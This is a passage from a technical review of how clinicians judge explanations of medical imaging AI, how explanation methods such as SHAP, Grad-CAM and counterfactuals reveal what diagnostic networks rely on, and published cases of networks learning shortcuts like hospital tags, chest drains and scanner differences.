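Many clinicians would accept good test results in place of an explanation, though they differ on whose tests count. One doctor in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* wanted to know the tool's sensitivity, its specificity and what the researchers had compared it against, as with any other medical investigation. Serbian radiologists in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* wanted AI to be scientifically validated and assessed by an independent body, and they wanted to test it themselves on "thousands and thousands of mammograms". Even then, they would not trust it completely. In Zhang's survey, 39.4% of physicians said developers needed to validate a model on Chinese patients.

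Testing a network on similar patients shows clinicians how well it currently performs in their own setting. But the test would not reveal the tag network's reliance on tags wherever the local films carry the same tags as the training images.

Validation also has a large role in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025), the most prominent attempt to settle what trust in health AI requires. Eighteen experts met for a three-day workshop in Lausanne in 2022, agreed on a framework and five case studies, developed the cases in small groups and then compared them. The framework covers the setting where people use a system, the people involved, the beliefs and norms that shape their view of it, what makes the system trustworthy, and the effects of trusting it.

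On diagnostic imaging, the 18 experts are concerned that the lack of explainability limits a physician's ability to recheck the output. They add that a technically accurate explanation can fail to help if it has no clear connection to clinical knowledge. But they also cite evidence that physicians do not necessarily mind the lack of an explanation if researchers have properly validated the system and other detailed information about it is available. Their consensus is expert opinion rather than a measurement of what clinicians want, and only four of them had a background in medicine, compared with eight in philosophy.

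One of their examples shows a limit to any requirement for explanations. The system reports, without a radiologist, on chest X-rays it considers normal, and passes the rest on. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, its sensitivity was 99.8% and its specificity 36.4%, so out of 1,000 healthy people it would clear about 364. No radiologist would read an explanation attached to those 364 images, so the case for using the system has to come from testing.

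### Explanation and justification

Clinicians who ask for an explanation sometimes want other evidence that the diagnosis is correct. *CheXplain* distinguishes explanation, which describes how the AI got from the image to its output, from justification, which supports the output with information from outside that process. A marked region on the X-ray is part of an explanation, while the patient's earlier X-rays, images from similar patients and the prevalence of the disease are justifications.

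The researchers first surveyed 39 referring physicians and 38 radiologists in the US. They asked both groups what information radiologists use to explain results to referring physicians. Both most often named comparison with earlier images or other types of scan. The researchers also asked the referring physicians about an imaginary "AI radiologist", described as a program that produces the observations found in a normal report. Only a third of them said they would trust it, while 38 of the 39 said they were likely or very likely to trust a human radiologist.

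Next, the team designed eight features with a lung specialist, a radiologist and an allergist. Five of the eight were justifications. They built a working prototype and tested it with four physicians and two medical students, who rated the comparisons between images most helpful. The team concluded that referring physicians often want justification, and recommended giving more explanation to radiologists and more justification to the doctors who receive their reports.

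*CheXplain* provides much better evidence about referring physicians than about radiologists. The survey did not ask radiologists what they would want from an AI, only one radiologist took part in the design sessions, and the final trial included none. It is plausible that radiologists care more about which parts of an image a network relied on, but *CheXplain* can't establish this.

The distinction between justification and explanation matters for artifacts because a justification can be sound even when the network's reasoning is not. Suppose the tag network flags a patient whose previous X-ray showed the same disease. The old X-ray is a good reason to believe the diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether the network relied on the tag. It may even mislead clinicians. Two participants in the final trial mistook a justification for an explanation and thought the AI had analysed the patient's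 earlier images, when it had used only the current one.

### When explanations conflict

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care, held to find out whether this bothers clinicians. The tool in the study used hospital records, not diagnostic images, to predict up to eight hours ahead that a patient's condition would trigger a warning.

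Each participant saw predictions for two patients. For each prediction, two methods each listed the three main factors behind it. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. These conflicts did not greatly concern the clinicians, as long as the alerts were accurate.

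Because the researchers chose only correct predictions, the study cannot show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for a false alert. It does suggest that a correct answer makes people tolerate a bad explanation. That tolerance would be harmful if the network relied on a shortcut, since a wrong reason for a right answer is often the only warning before another hospital starts using the network.

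Rahman and colleagues also concluded that explanations matter most for initial trust and become less important as clinicians gain experience with a tool. This was largely a forecast, because eleven participants had used only decision-support tools without AI and the other three had used no computer-based ones.

### How often clinicians mention artifacts

Clinicians rarely say that they want explanations to check whether a network relies on spurious artifacts such as hospital tags and pen marks, although this is a common claim about them. Such artifacts are not among the trust factors reported by Gotta et al. or Partridge et al., the answers in the *CheXplain* survey, or the themes in Chupetlovska's interviews.

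The surveys are weak evidence of indifference to artifacts, because people seldom volunteer an answer that a questionnaire does not offer. The interviews are stronger evidence, because the radiologists in Chupetlovska's study could raise any topic, and seven had helped to train, test or develop algorithms. They talked about liability, privacy and becoming too dependent on AI. They came closest to mentioning artifacts when they said they wanted a tool to perform consistently across scanners and protocols, and wanted to know what might cause it to malfunction. Some may not have mentioned shortcuts because they regard them as one more cause of inaccuracy.

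The skin cancer choice experiment came closest to a direct question. One of its options was an AI that did not explain individual cases but had been shown in a clinical trial to focus on biologically relevant structures. This alternative is attractive for artifacts in particular, because researchers check the network's reasoning and can examine thousands of images before any patient depends on the result.

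### From stated wishes to behaviour

Most of these studies drew on small or self-selected groups. Partridge's response rate was 16.2%, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Rahman's team recruited current and former collaborators, then asked them for further contacts. All 18 of Chupetlovska's interviewees had already used AI. Zhang's large sample reduces random error, but doctors' views on a prescribing tool may not apply to tools that read images.

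Many respondents were also predicting how they would react to AI they had hardly used. More than half of the dermatologists in Partridge's study had never used AI for clinical work, and 41% said they lacked the experience to judge its accuracy. Respondents to the *CheXplain* survey were answering questions about an "AI radiologist" that did not exist.

Even clinicians who want explanations may not have time to read them. One participant in the electrocardiogram study said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less", because there was already too much to deal with. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reports that clinicians found explanations useful in 20 of 22 assessments, but clinicians who rate a heat map as useful in a study might still ignore it on a busy shift.

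Observing clinicians at work avoids some of these problems. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who were using AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' judgments and came without explanations, which left radiologists in all three departments more uncertain. Two departments did not incorporate the AI's results into their final judgments. Radiologists in the third regularly did, after making an effort to work out how the results related to their own findings.

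## How explanation methods show what a network used

The most direct way to find out what a network used is to change part of the image and run the network again. Several explanation methods automate this. Others trace the network's calculation backwards, or replace the network with a model that people can inspect. These methods give different information about the network, and each can miss a different kind of artifact.

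### Prediction difference analysis

Zintgraf and colleagues based prediction difference analysis on a 2008 method by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko. The analysis measures how much a diagnosis depends on each part of an image by removing that part.

A network can't process an image with a hole in it, because it needs a number for every pixel. Filling the hole with grey would add a new object that might itself change the output. The method therefore fills it with content that could plausibly have been there:

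1. Choose a square patch, for example 10 × 10 pixels.
2. Take the pixels just around it, out to a square of 14 × 14, and draw a random filling that fits them.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the probability of the diagnosis. Repeat with other fillings, usually ten in all, and average the probabilities.
4. Compare this average with the probability for the original image.
5. Move the patch and start again, until overlapping patches have covered the whole image. Each pixel's score is the average over all the patches that contained it.

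The filled-in pixel values come from a multivariate normal distribution, which describes how the values of neighbouring pixels vary together. In the 2016 version, Zintgraf and colleagues estimated this distribution from about 25,000 patches of everyday photographs.

The comparison in step 4 uses a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log2 odds(c|x) − log2 odds(c|x without the patch), with odds = p/(1 − p)

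Here c is the diagnosis, x is the image and p is the probability the network gives. A weight of 1 bit means that the patch doubled the odds of the diagnosis. Patches with positive weights appear in red, and those with negative weights, whose removal made the network more certain, appear in blue. Because the log odds are undefined when p is 0 or 1, the software first replaces p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K the number of possible diagnoses.

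This method is slow because it runs the network many times. A 10 × 10 patch has 46,225 possible positions in an image of 224 × 224 pixels, and filling each one ten times would take more than 460,000 runs. In 2017, analyzing one photograph took 20 to 70 minutes on average, depending on the network.

### A right diagnosis for the wrong reason

For example, a chest X-ray might have a hospital tag in the corner and an opacity, a whitish area in the lung caused by pneumonia. The network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90.

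| Image given to the network | p | Odds | log2 odds | Weight of the removed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 9.00 | 3.17 | |
| Without the tag | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.58 | 2.58 bits |
| Without the opacity | 0.88 | 7.33 | 2.87 | 0.30 bits |

Removing the tag cuts the odds to a sixth, while removing the opacity hardly changes them. The heat map would show a deep red tag and a faintly tinted lung. The patient does have pneumonia, so an accuracy test would count this image as a success, even though the prediction depends mainly on the tag rather than the opacity.

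The table treats the tag as a single patch. If a real tag is several patches wide, the pixels around each patch also belong to the tag, and the filling may partly restore the lettering. This lowers the tag's weight, because the method is designed to score a patch highly only if it matters to the network and is hard to predict from its surroundings. The filling can also be unrealistic for the image as a whole. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) points out that the filling depends only on nearby pixels, although the same patch can mean different things in different contexts.

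Removing one part at a time can hide evidence, too. Suppose p falls to 0.10 when both the tag and the opacity are removed. Their combined weight is 6.34 bits, but their separate weights add up to only 2.88, because either one largely makes up for the loss of the other. If an X-ray had two tags and either was enough for the diagnosis, both would score zero. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) avoids this by keeping one patch and removing everything else.

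### SHAP and LIME

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) deals with the same problem by removing regions of the image in combination. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible team. Here, the players are the image regions, and the payoff is the rise in the probability of the diagnosis.

In the example, the tag raises the probability by 0.78 when the opacity is absent (from 0.10 to 0.88) and by 0.30 when it is present (from 0.60 to 0.90). Its share is the average, 0.54. The opacity adds 0.50 without the tag and 0.02 with it, so its share is 0.26. The shares add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.10 and 0.90. They describe the network more fairly than the table does, since the opacity alone would have made pneumonia the more likely diagnosis.

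Twenty regions have more than a million combinations, so the software tests only some of them. The clinician sees the regions coloured by their shares, and the result depends on where the software drew the boundaries between regions. Sun and colleagues suggest that SHAP detected their pasted hospital tag easily because a single region could cover it, whereas it struggled with bright vertical lines. The result also depends on what the software uses to cover the regions. If it uses black, a black border around the film gets no share, even if the network depends on it.

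LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also hides combinations of regions. It then fits a simple model that predicts the network's output from which regions are visible, and colours the regions by their weights in that model. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) report in *Attri-Net* that such methods are commonly criticised because their explanations can differ strongly from one run to the next.

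### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) needs no altered images. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, describe it as one of the most commonly used ways to make heat maps. It starts from the network's last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids, each recording where a certain pattern occurred. For every grid, the software calculates how fast the score for the diagnosis would rise if the grid's values rose, and averages this rate over all positions. It then adds up the grids with these averages as weights and sets negative totals to zero:

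heat map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

A_k is grid k and α_k is its average rate. The software enlarges the result and lays it over the X-ray as a blurred colour overlay.

The heatmap is coarse. ResNet-50, a widely used network design, reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. That is enough to show a tag in a corner, but it may merge a thin pen mark with the mole next to it. Each cell also draws on pixels far outside its own square, so the decisive pixels may lie outside the lung even when a cell over the lung is red.

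The averaging can introduce another error. Imagine a pattern that occurs in both the tag and the lung, in a network that responds to it only at the tag's position. The average rate applies to the whole grid, so the lung lights up as well. (ResNet-50 avoids this particular error because its last step treats all positions alike.)

Researchers often judge heat maps by whether they highlight the lesion. One measure, the Pointing Game, records how often the hottest pixel falls inside the area that experts marked. Aktas and colleagues cite a mammography study in which Grad-CAM scored only 0.41. Even a perfect score would show only that the map is plausible, meaning it matches what a clinician expects. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out that a classifier may use evidence from both inside and outside a lesion. Earlier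 work had shown that tumour type can be predicted from information outside the tumour in a widely used set of brain scans.

### Artifacts with no location

Heat maps work best for artifacts that occupy a small area where no disease could be. They work worst for cues such as overall brightness, which is spread across the whole image. Replacing a 10 × 10 patch, which is 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image, hardly changes the average brightness. Prediction difference analysis also matches each filling to the surrounding pixels, so the filling in a bright image is bright too, and the brightness cue remains in every test.

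SHAP would divide the credit for brightness among all the regions. If brightness raised the probability by 0.80 and there were 50 equal regions, each would get 0.016. Grad-CAM would tend to produce an even heatmap. Software usually scales the colours to the strongest value in the image, so tiny differences between regions could look like meaningful hot spots.

The same applies to the type of scanner, which can leave a faint texture everywhere. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* found signs of such a pattern in chest X-ray networks trained to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The regions that contributed to its measure of shortcut learning were spread widely across the image. According to the paper, this is not certain, partly because the effusion does not always appear in the same place.

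Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found another sign that networks use more than the obvious lesion. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, they audited several systems, including a classifier that receives only the X-ray. It kept 93.7% of its correct answers when they blacked out a region where radiologists had marked the finding. Some X-rays had a second marked region that stayed visible, but the figure was still 92.6% for those with only one. The classifier may have used other genuine signs of disease in the rest of the image, or cues that merely tend to occur with disease, and this test can't distinguish the two.

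### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an X-ray altered so that the network gives a different diagnosis. The clinician sees the original and the altered version, sometimes with a third picture marking the differences. Comparing them can show which region the network used and how, for example that a larger heart would have led to a diagnosis of heart disease. If the difference has nothing to do with the disease, the network may have learned a shortcut.

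One counterfactual is rarely enough. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends producing a varied set, in which each image ideally changes a single feature. In the worked example, adding an opacity to an image with neither a tag nor an opacity raises the network's probability of pneumonia from 0.10 to 0.60, while adding a tag instead raises it to 0.88. Either change reverses the diagnosis, so a clinician who saw only the image with the added opacity would have no reason to suspect the tag.

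Most methods create these images with a second network, a generator trained to produce realistic pictures. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that this explains one black box with another. If the healthy version of an X-ray has a smaller heart, heart size may have influenced the diagnosis, or the generator may have shrunk the heart because it learned that healthy people tend to have smaller ones.

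Kelly and colleagues' method needs no generator. Given a brain scan that the classifier labels healthy, it finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased. It covers parts of the diseased scan in many combinations to search for a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the diagnosis. It then marks a small rectangle on the healthy scan and shifts the pixel values inside it towards those in the set, enlarging the rectangle if necessary, until the diagnosis changes. Because the classifier's responses guide every step, the result may look medically absurd. Kelly and colleagues consider this useful, since a trivial edit that produces a diagnosis of cancer exposes a fault in the classifier.

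Small edits like these cannot show whether a network relies on overall brightness. A generator can alter the whole image, so it might reveal this, but clinicians could easily overlook a slight change in contrast.

### Concepts and similar cases

Concept-based methods can test for cues that have no location in the image, if someone thinks to test for them. The best-known is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To test for chest drains, researchers collect X-rays with and without drains and record the network's internal signals for each. They fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups, which gives a "drain direction" in those signals. Then they take X-rays of collapsed lungs and check whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a collapsed lung. If it would in 92 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.92.

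The clinician sees a number for each concept, in familiar terms. The same procedure would work for scanner type, with images from two scanners as the examples. But the score describes the network's behaviour over a set of images, so it does not show whether a drain influenced a particular patient's diagnosis. It also counts only how often the network's output for the diagnosis would rise, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. A related method, ACE (automated concept-based explanations), looks for concepts automatically by grouping similar image segments, but experts still have to work out what each group means.

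Example-based explanations show the clinician similar cases. Some systems retrieve these cases from a database. Prototype networks compare regions of the new image with typical regions learned in training and base the diagnosis on how similar they are. The clinician sees pairs of regions that the network treats as similar.

A network can match two regions for a reason the clinician doesn't notice. Both may show an opacity, for example, while the match depends on scanner texture. In a prototype network built on ResNet-50, the match may also depend on pixels outside the displayed region. *This actually looks like that* (2024) reduces the influence of these pixels with a network that analyses the image in patches of 33 × 33 pixels. That network performed about as well as standard networks at detecting drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina.

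### Models built to be inspected

Attri-Net, an inherently interpretable model for chest X-rays, bases its diagnoses on counterfactuals. For each disease, a generator produces a map of the changes that would make the X-ray look like one from a patient without that disease. The generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish the altered X-rays from real ones without the disease, and a penalty discourages unnecessary changes. A logistic regression then calculates the probability of the disease from a reduced version of the map alone. The clinician sees the map weighted by the regression's coefficients. Sun, Woerner and colleagues also combine these coefficients with the average map for a disease to show what the model relies on in general.

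This design should be good at exposing tags. If only diseased images have a tag, the generator has to erase it to make them look healthy, so the tag appears on the map. *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023), which introduced Attri-Net, describes the maps as containing all the evidence for a disease in the image. But only the last step can be inspected, because the generator is a deep network and nobody can read from its parameters why it changed a particular area. A faint change across the whole image would also be hard to see.

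The sparse BagNet is simpler. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, used it to detect early diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It divides a retinal photograph into about 3,600 overlapping patches of 33 × 33 pixels and scores each one separately. The average of the scores determines the probability. Training minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty on the size of the scores:

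loss = classification error + λ · Σ |patch score|

The penalty, with strength λ, pushes most scores towards zero. The clinician sees up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence. On retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had annotated, 94% of the boxes contained a lesion, compared with 66% for a post hoc method, Guided Backpropagation, applied to a standard network.

A patch score can depend only on pixels within its patch, whereas a cell in Grad-CAM can also depend on pixels elsewhere in the image. On the main test set, the patch-based model was almost as accurate as a standard ResNet-50 (90.6% against 91.4%), but its AUC was lower (0.904 against 0.935). The design suits early retinopathy because the lesions are small, but Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the explanations may be poor when lesions cover much of the retina. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model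 for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds a component that links distant parts of the image, but this weakens the guarantee that each score reflects only its own patch.

Even a faithful model can mislead a clinician who sees only part of its calculation. Suppose a camera adds 0.5 to every patch score, and 12 patches with lesions score an extra 50 each. The camera raises the average over all 3,600 patches by 0.5, while the lesions raise it by 12 × 50 / 3,600, or about 0.17. The boxes would mark the lesions, although the camera had three times as much influence. The training penalty discourages the use of such widespread evidence but does not rule it out.

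### Written rationales

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and replies in text, which can include reasons for a diagnosis. The model writes these reasons the same way it writes any other text, choosing each word based on the image, the question and the words so far. This process doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons determined the diagnosis, even when they are as fluent as a radiologist's report.

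An explanation written after an answer cannot have influenced it. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four small open models to classify mammograms, state their confidence and then explain the answer in one sentence. In one case, a model correctly chose the category for an incomplete examination but described the breast as normal, a finding that belongs in a different category. Another model gave the same description and chose the category that matched it, which was wrong. Most answers agreed with their rationales, but on the main diagnostic task both were wrong in 56% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

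When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can affect the answer, though not always. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail in a model's reasoning, such as left to right, and inserted the edited text as if the model had just written it. The answer changed to match in 73.5% of relevant cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models often gave worse answers to medical image questions when they wrote out their reasoning first than when they answered directly.

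A model's answer can follow from its reasoning even if that reasoning has little to do with the image. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without any images, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

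Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar weakness when they did supply X-rays. They asked five vision-language models yes-or-no questions, then swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite correct answer. LLaVA-Med answered yes every time. Another model changed its answers regardless of the finding, and the other three changed only about half of the answers they had got right. The researchers did not ask for rationales, but an answer that stays the same whatever the X-ray contains cannot be based on any feature of the X-ray.

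Aktas and colleagues recommend judging a rationale separately on its clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the image and faithfulness. A vision-language model that behaved like the network in the worked example might write that an opacity in the lung suggests pneumonia. That sentence would be useful, accurate and grounded in the X-ray, and a radiologist checking the X-ray would find the opacity. But the sentence would be unfaithful because it leaves out the tag the model used.

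## Artifacts found in trained diagnostic networks

Researchers have documented shortcuts in networks for chest X-rays, skin photographs, brain scans and several other kinds of image. They found some of these with explanation methods, and others by testing a network at a different hospital, reading through its mistakes, covering up the diseased organ, or comparing its results with what the hospital had recorded about each image.

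### A pneumonia network that recognized hospitals

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied pneumonia on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

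A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third source, Indiana. Testing the two original sources separately also revealed a problem, even without the Indiana images. The network's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images and 0.733 on the NIH images, both much lower than on the mixture.

The mixed set of Mount Sinai and NIH images is easier because the AUC measures how often a diseased image is ranked above a healthy one. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, so in nearly three quarters of these pairs the diseased image comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. Recognizing the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-ray, reached an AUC of 0.861.

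The team then trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted the corners of the film, where technicians place a metal token to mark left and right. But when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough for the network to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Erasing the token would therefore have left the network able to identify the hospital from other parts of the image.

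The best evidence that the pneumonia network exploited these differences comes from varying its training data. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they raised Mount Sinai's rate to 9.9% and cut the NIH's to 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

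A network trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network could distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned the reason only afterwards, by looking through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

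The drop in Indiana is less precise than it looks, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labels were also broader and included any report in which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Neither problem explains why changing the balance between the hospitals changed the results so much.

### When the second hospital has the same shortcut

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported networks that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied explanation methods to such networks and found that they relied on confounding factors, such as text markers and image borders, rather than signs of disease. This is the only well-known case in which researchers found the artifacts mainly through explanations.

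DeGrave and colleagues traced the fault to how developers had collected the images, calling it "a nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. If images of infected patients come from one source and images of everyone else from another, any difference between the sources also distinguishes the two groups. Developers had collected data the same way for CT scans and for other diseases.

They also warned that testing on external data is not enough. A second test set assembled from two other sources can contain the same kind of difference, just as a second hospital may also tag its sickest patients. Good results at an outside hospital are therefore stronger evidence when the tester knows how its images differ from the training images.

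Developers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before they train a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one non-medical cue. If a detective for sharpness can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains a sharpness shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This shows that a network trained on COVIDx could exploit those cues, but not that any particular network does.

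### Chest drains and the network's mistakes

A radiologist found the best-known shortcut for pneumothorax (collapsed lung), the presence of a chest drain, by reading a network's errors. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used an existing network for the NIH's public collection of 112,120 X-rays. The radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network had missed were in patients without a chest drain.

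A chest drain is the usual treatment for pneumothorax, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. A radiologist labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set, and 80% of them had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, while the overall figure of 0.87 matched the published results for this kind of network. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without. It therefore performed worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

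That gap doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, since patients with drains may differ in other ways. *Slicing Through Bias (2024)* provides better evidence. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax networks performed differently on men and women, and drains are not equally common in the two groups. The researchers compared performance on men and women in CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays, before and after balancing the data for drains. The difference was statistically significant before balancing (p < 0.001) but not after (p > 0.1), and they concluded that the drain shortcut caused much of it.

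Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the drains without a radiologist. They used software to group the pneumothorax images by the network's internal signals, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. The same procedure did not separate the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays. Even when it works, someone has to examine the groups to identify what distinguishes them.

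*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis (2026)* identifies a limit of each approach. Splitting results by recorded attributes misses anything the hospital never recorded. Grouping by internal signals may miss irrelevant variation, because developers train networks to ignore it. The second objection seems more serious for poor image quality than for shortcuts, because a network that relies on a drain must represent it internally.

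### Testing a suspected artifact

Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion before removing it, so a network might learn to associate ink with melanoma. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues found that a network classified more benign moles as melanoma when there were markings beside them, which significantly reduced its specificity. Such errors could lead to unnecessary surgery.

Whether surgical ink misleads a network depends on the task. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas* kept images with surgical markings because every lesion in its data needed excision and none was benign. Ink could still mislead a network trained on them if doctors outlined the thicker melanomas more often.

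Other objects can bias a skin network towards a benign diagnosis. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a large public collection of skin images in which rulers and pen marks tend to appear beside malignant lesions and colourful sticking plasters beside benign ones. A network that learned to associate plasters with benign lesions could miss a melanoma because there was a plaster next to it.

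Image generators now let researchers run such tests without collecting new images. *RoentMod*, a system for altering chest X-rays, added one disease at a time to normal images. The researchers then ran existing networks on both versions and found that adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. Some of these increases may reflect ordinary confusion between diseases that look alike, so each one still needs medical judgment.

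### Hiding the diseased region

Researchers can use masking to test for spurious cues without suspecting a particular artifact in advance. They cover the part of the image where the disease should be visible and check whether the network can still detect it. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of truth* (2024) with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. A network trained on complete images detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with an AUC of 0.86 when they blacked out the lungs and 0.47 when they blacked out everything else.

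Using the exact outline of the lungs complicates this result, because fluid collects around the lung and some of it may lie outside the outline. The shape of the blacked-out area may also contain a clue. When the researchers kept a whole rectangle around the lungs, the AUC rose to 0.91. It is harder to find a legitimate reason why networks trained and tested on images with that whole rectangle missing still scored at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia.

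Sourget and colleagues also showed masked X-rays to a radiology resident with five years of experience. In the images without lungs, the resident found 2 of 35 cases of disease, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which remained visible. The test involved only one doctor, few images and no patient history, but the difference from the networks is large.

The team used SHAP to see what the network relied on. In some X-rays, SHAP highlighted a pacemaker, along with the heart itself, as evidence for an enlarged heart. This shortcut makes medical sense because patients with heart disease often have pacemakers. In images without lungs, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge of the film for no apparent reason.

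Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the hollow at its centre. In a collection of 1,345 retinal photographs, networks given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, while networks given everything except the disc had 0.58. SHAP also highlighted the disc. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one of the two diagnoses, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was responding to size, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. Masking and SHAP had both identified the right region, but neither could show that the network was using the wrong feature there.

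### Predictions that should be impossible

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) exposed shortcuts by training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, though the X-rays provide no medical basis for either prediction. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US research collection. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate and the accompanying heat maps as spurious.

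A person's knee doesn't reveal their diet, so the networks must have used something correlated with diet in this collection of images. "This goes beyond bias from clues of race or gender," Hill said in a Healthcare in Europe article, which reports that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. ZME Science reports that such patterns remained despite extensive efforts to standardize the images.

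The software draws a heat map of the knee even though no such map could be correct here. The same cues are present when a developer trains a network on these images to detect arthritis, and a heat map centred on the joint would then look reasonable.

### Searching the records

Hospitals record properties of the patient, the scanner and the settings for each image, and developers can check each property for shortcuts. Won and colleagues did this with breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients at one US university hospital. For each property with enough data, they built a training set in which every slice showing a tumour came from patients with one value of the property, and every slice without a tumour came from patients with another. They used the same split for validation, the check that developers run during training. They then tested the network on patients chosen at random.

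| Property tied to the tumour label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Image upright or upside down | 1.00 | 0.52 |

When the artifact was scanner field strength, ResNet-50 labelled every image from the weaker scanners as a tumour and every image from the stronger ones as healthy, although people can't tell them apart by eye. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same pattern for field strength and orientation.

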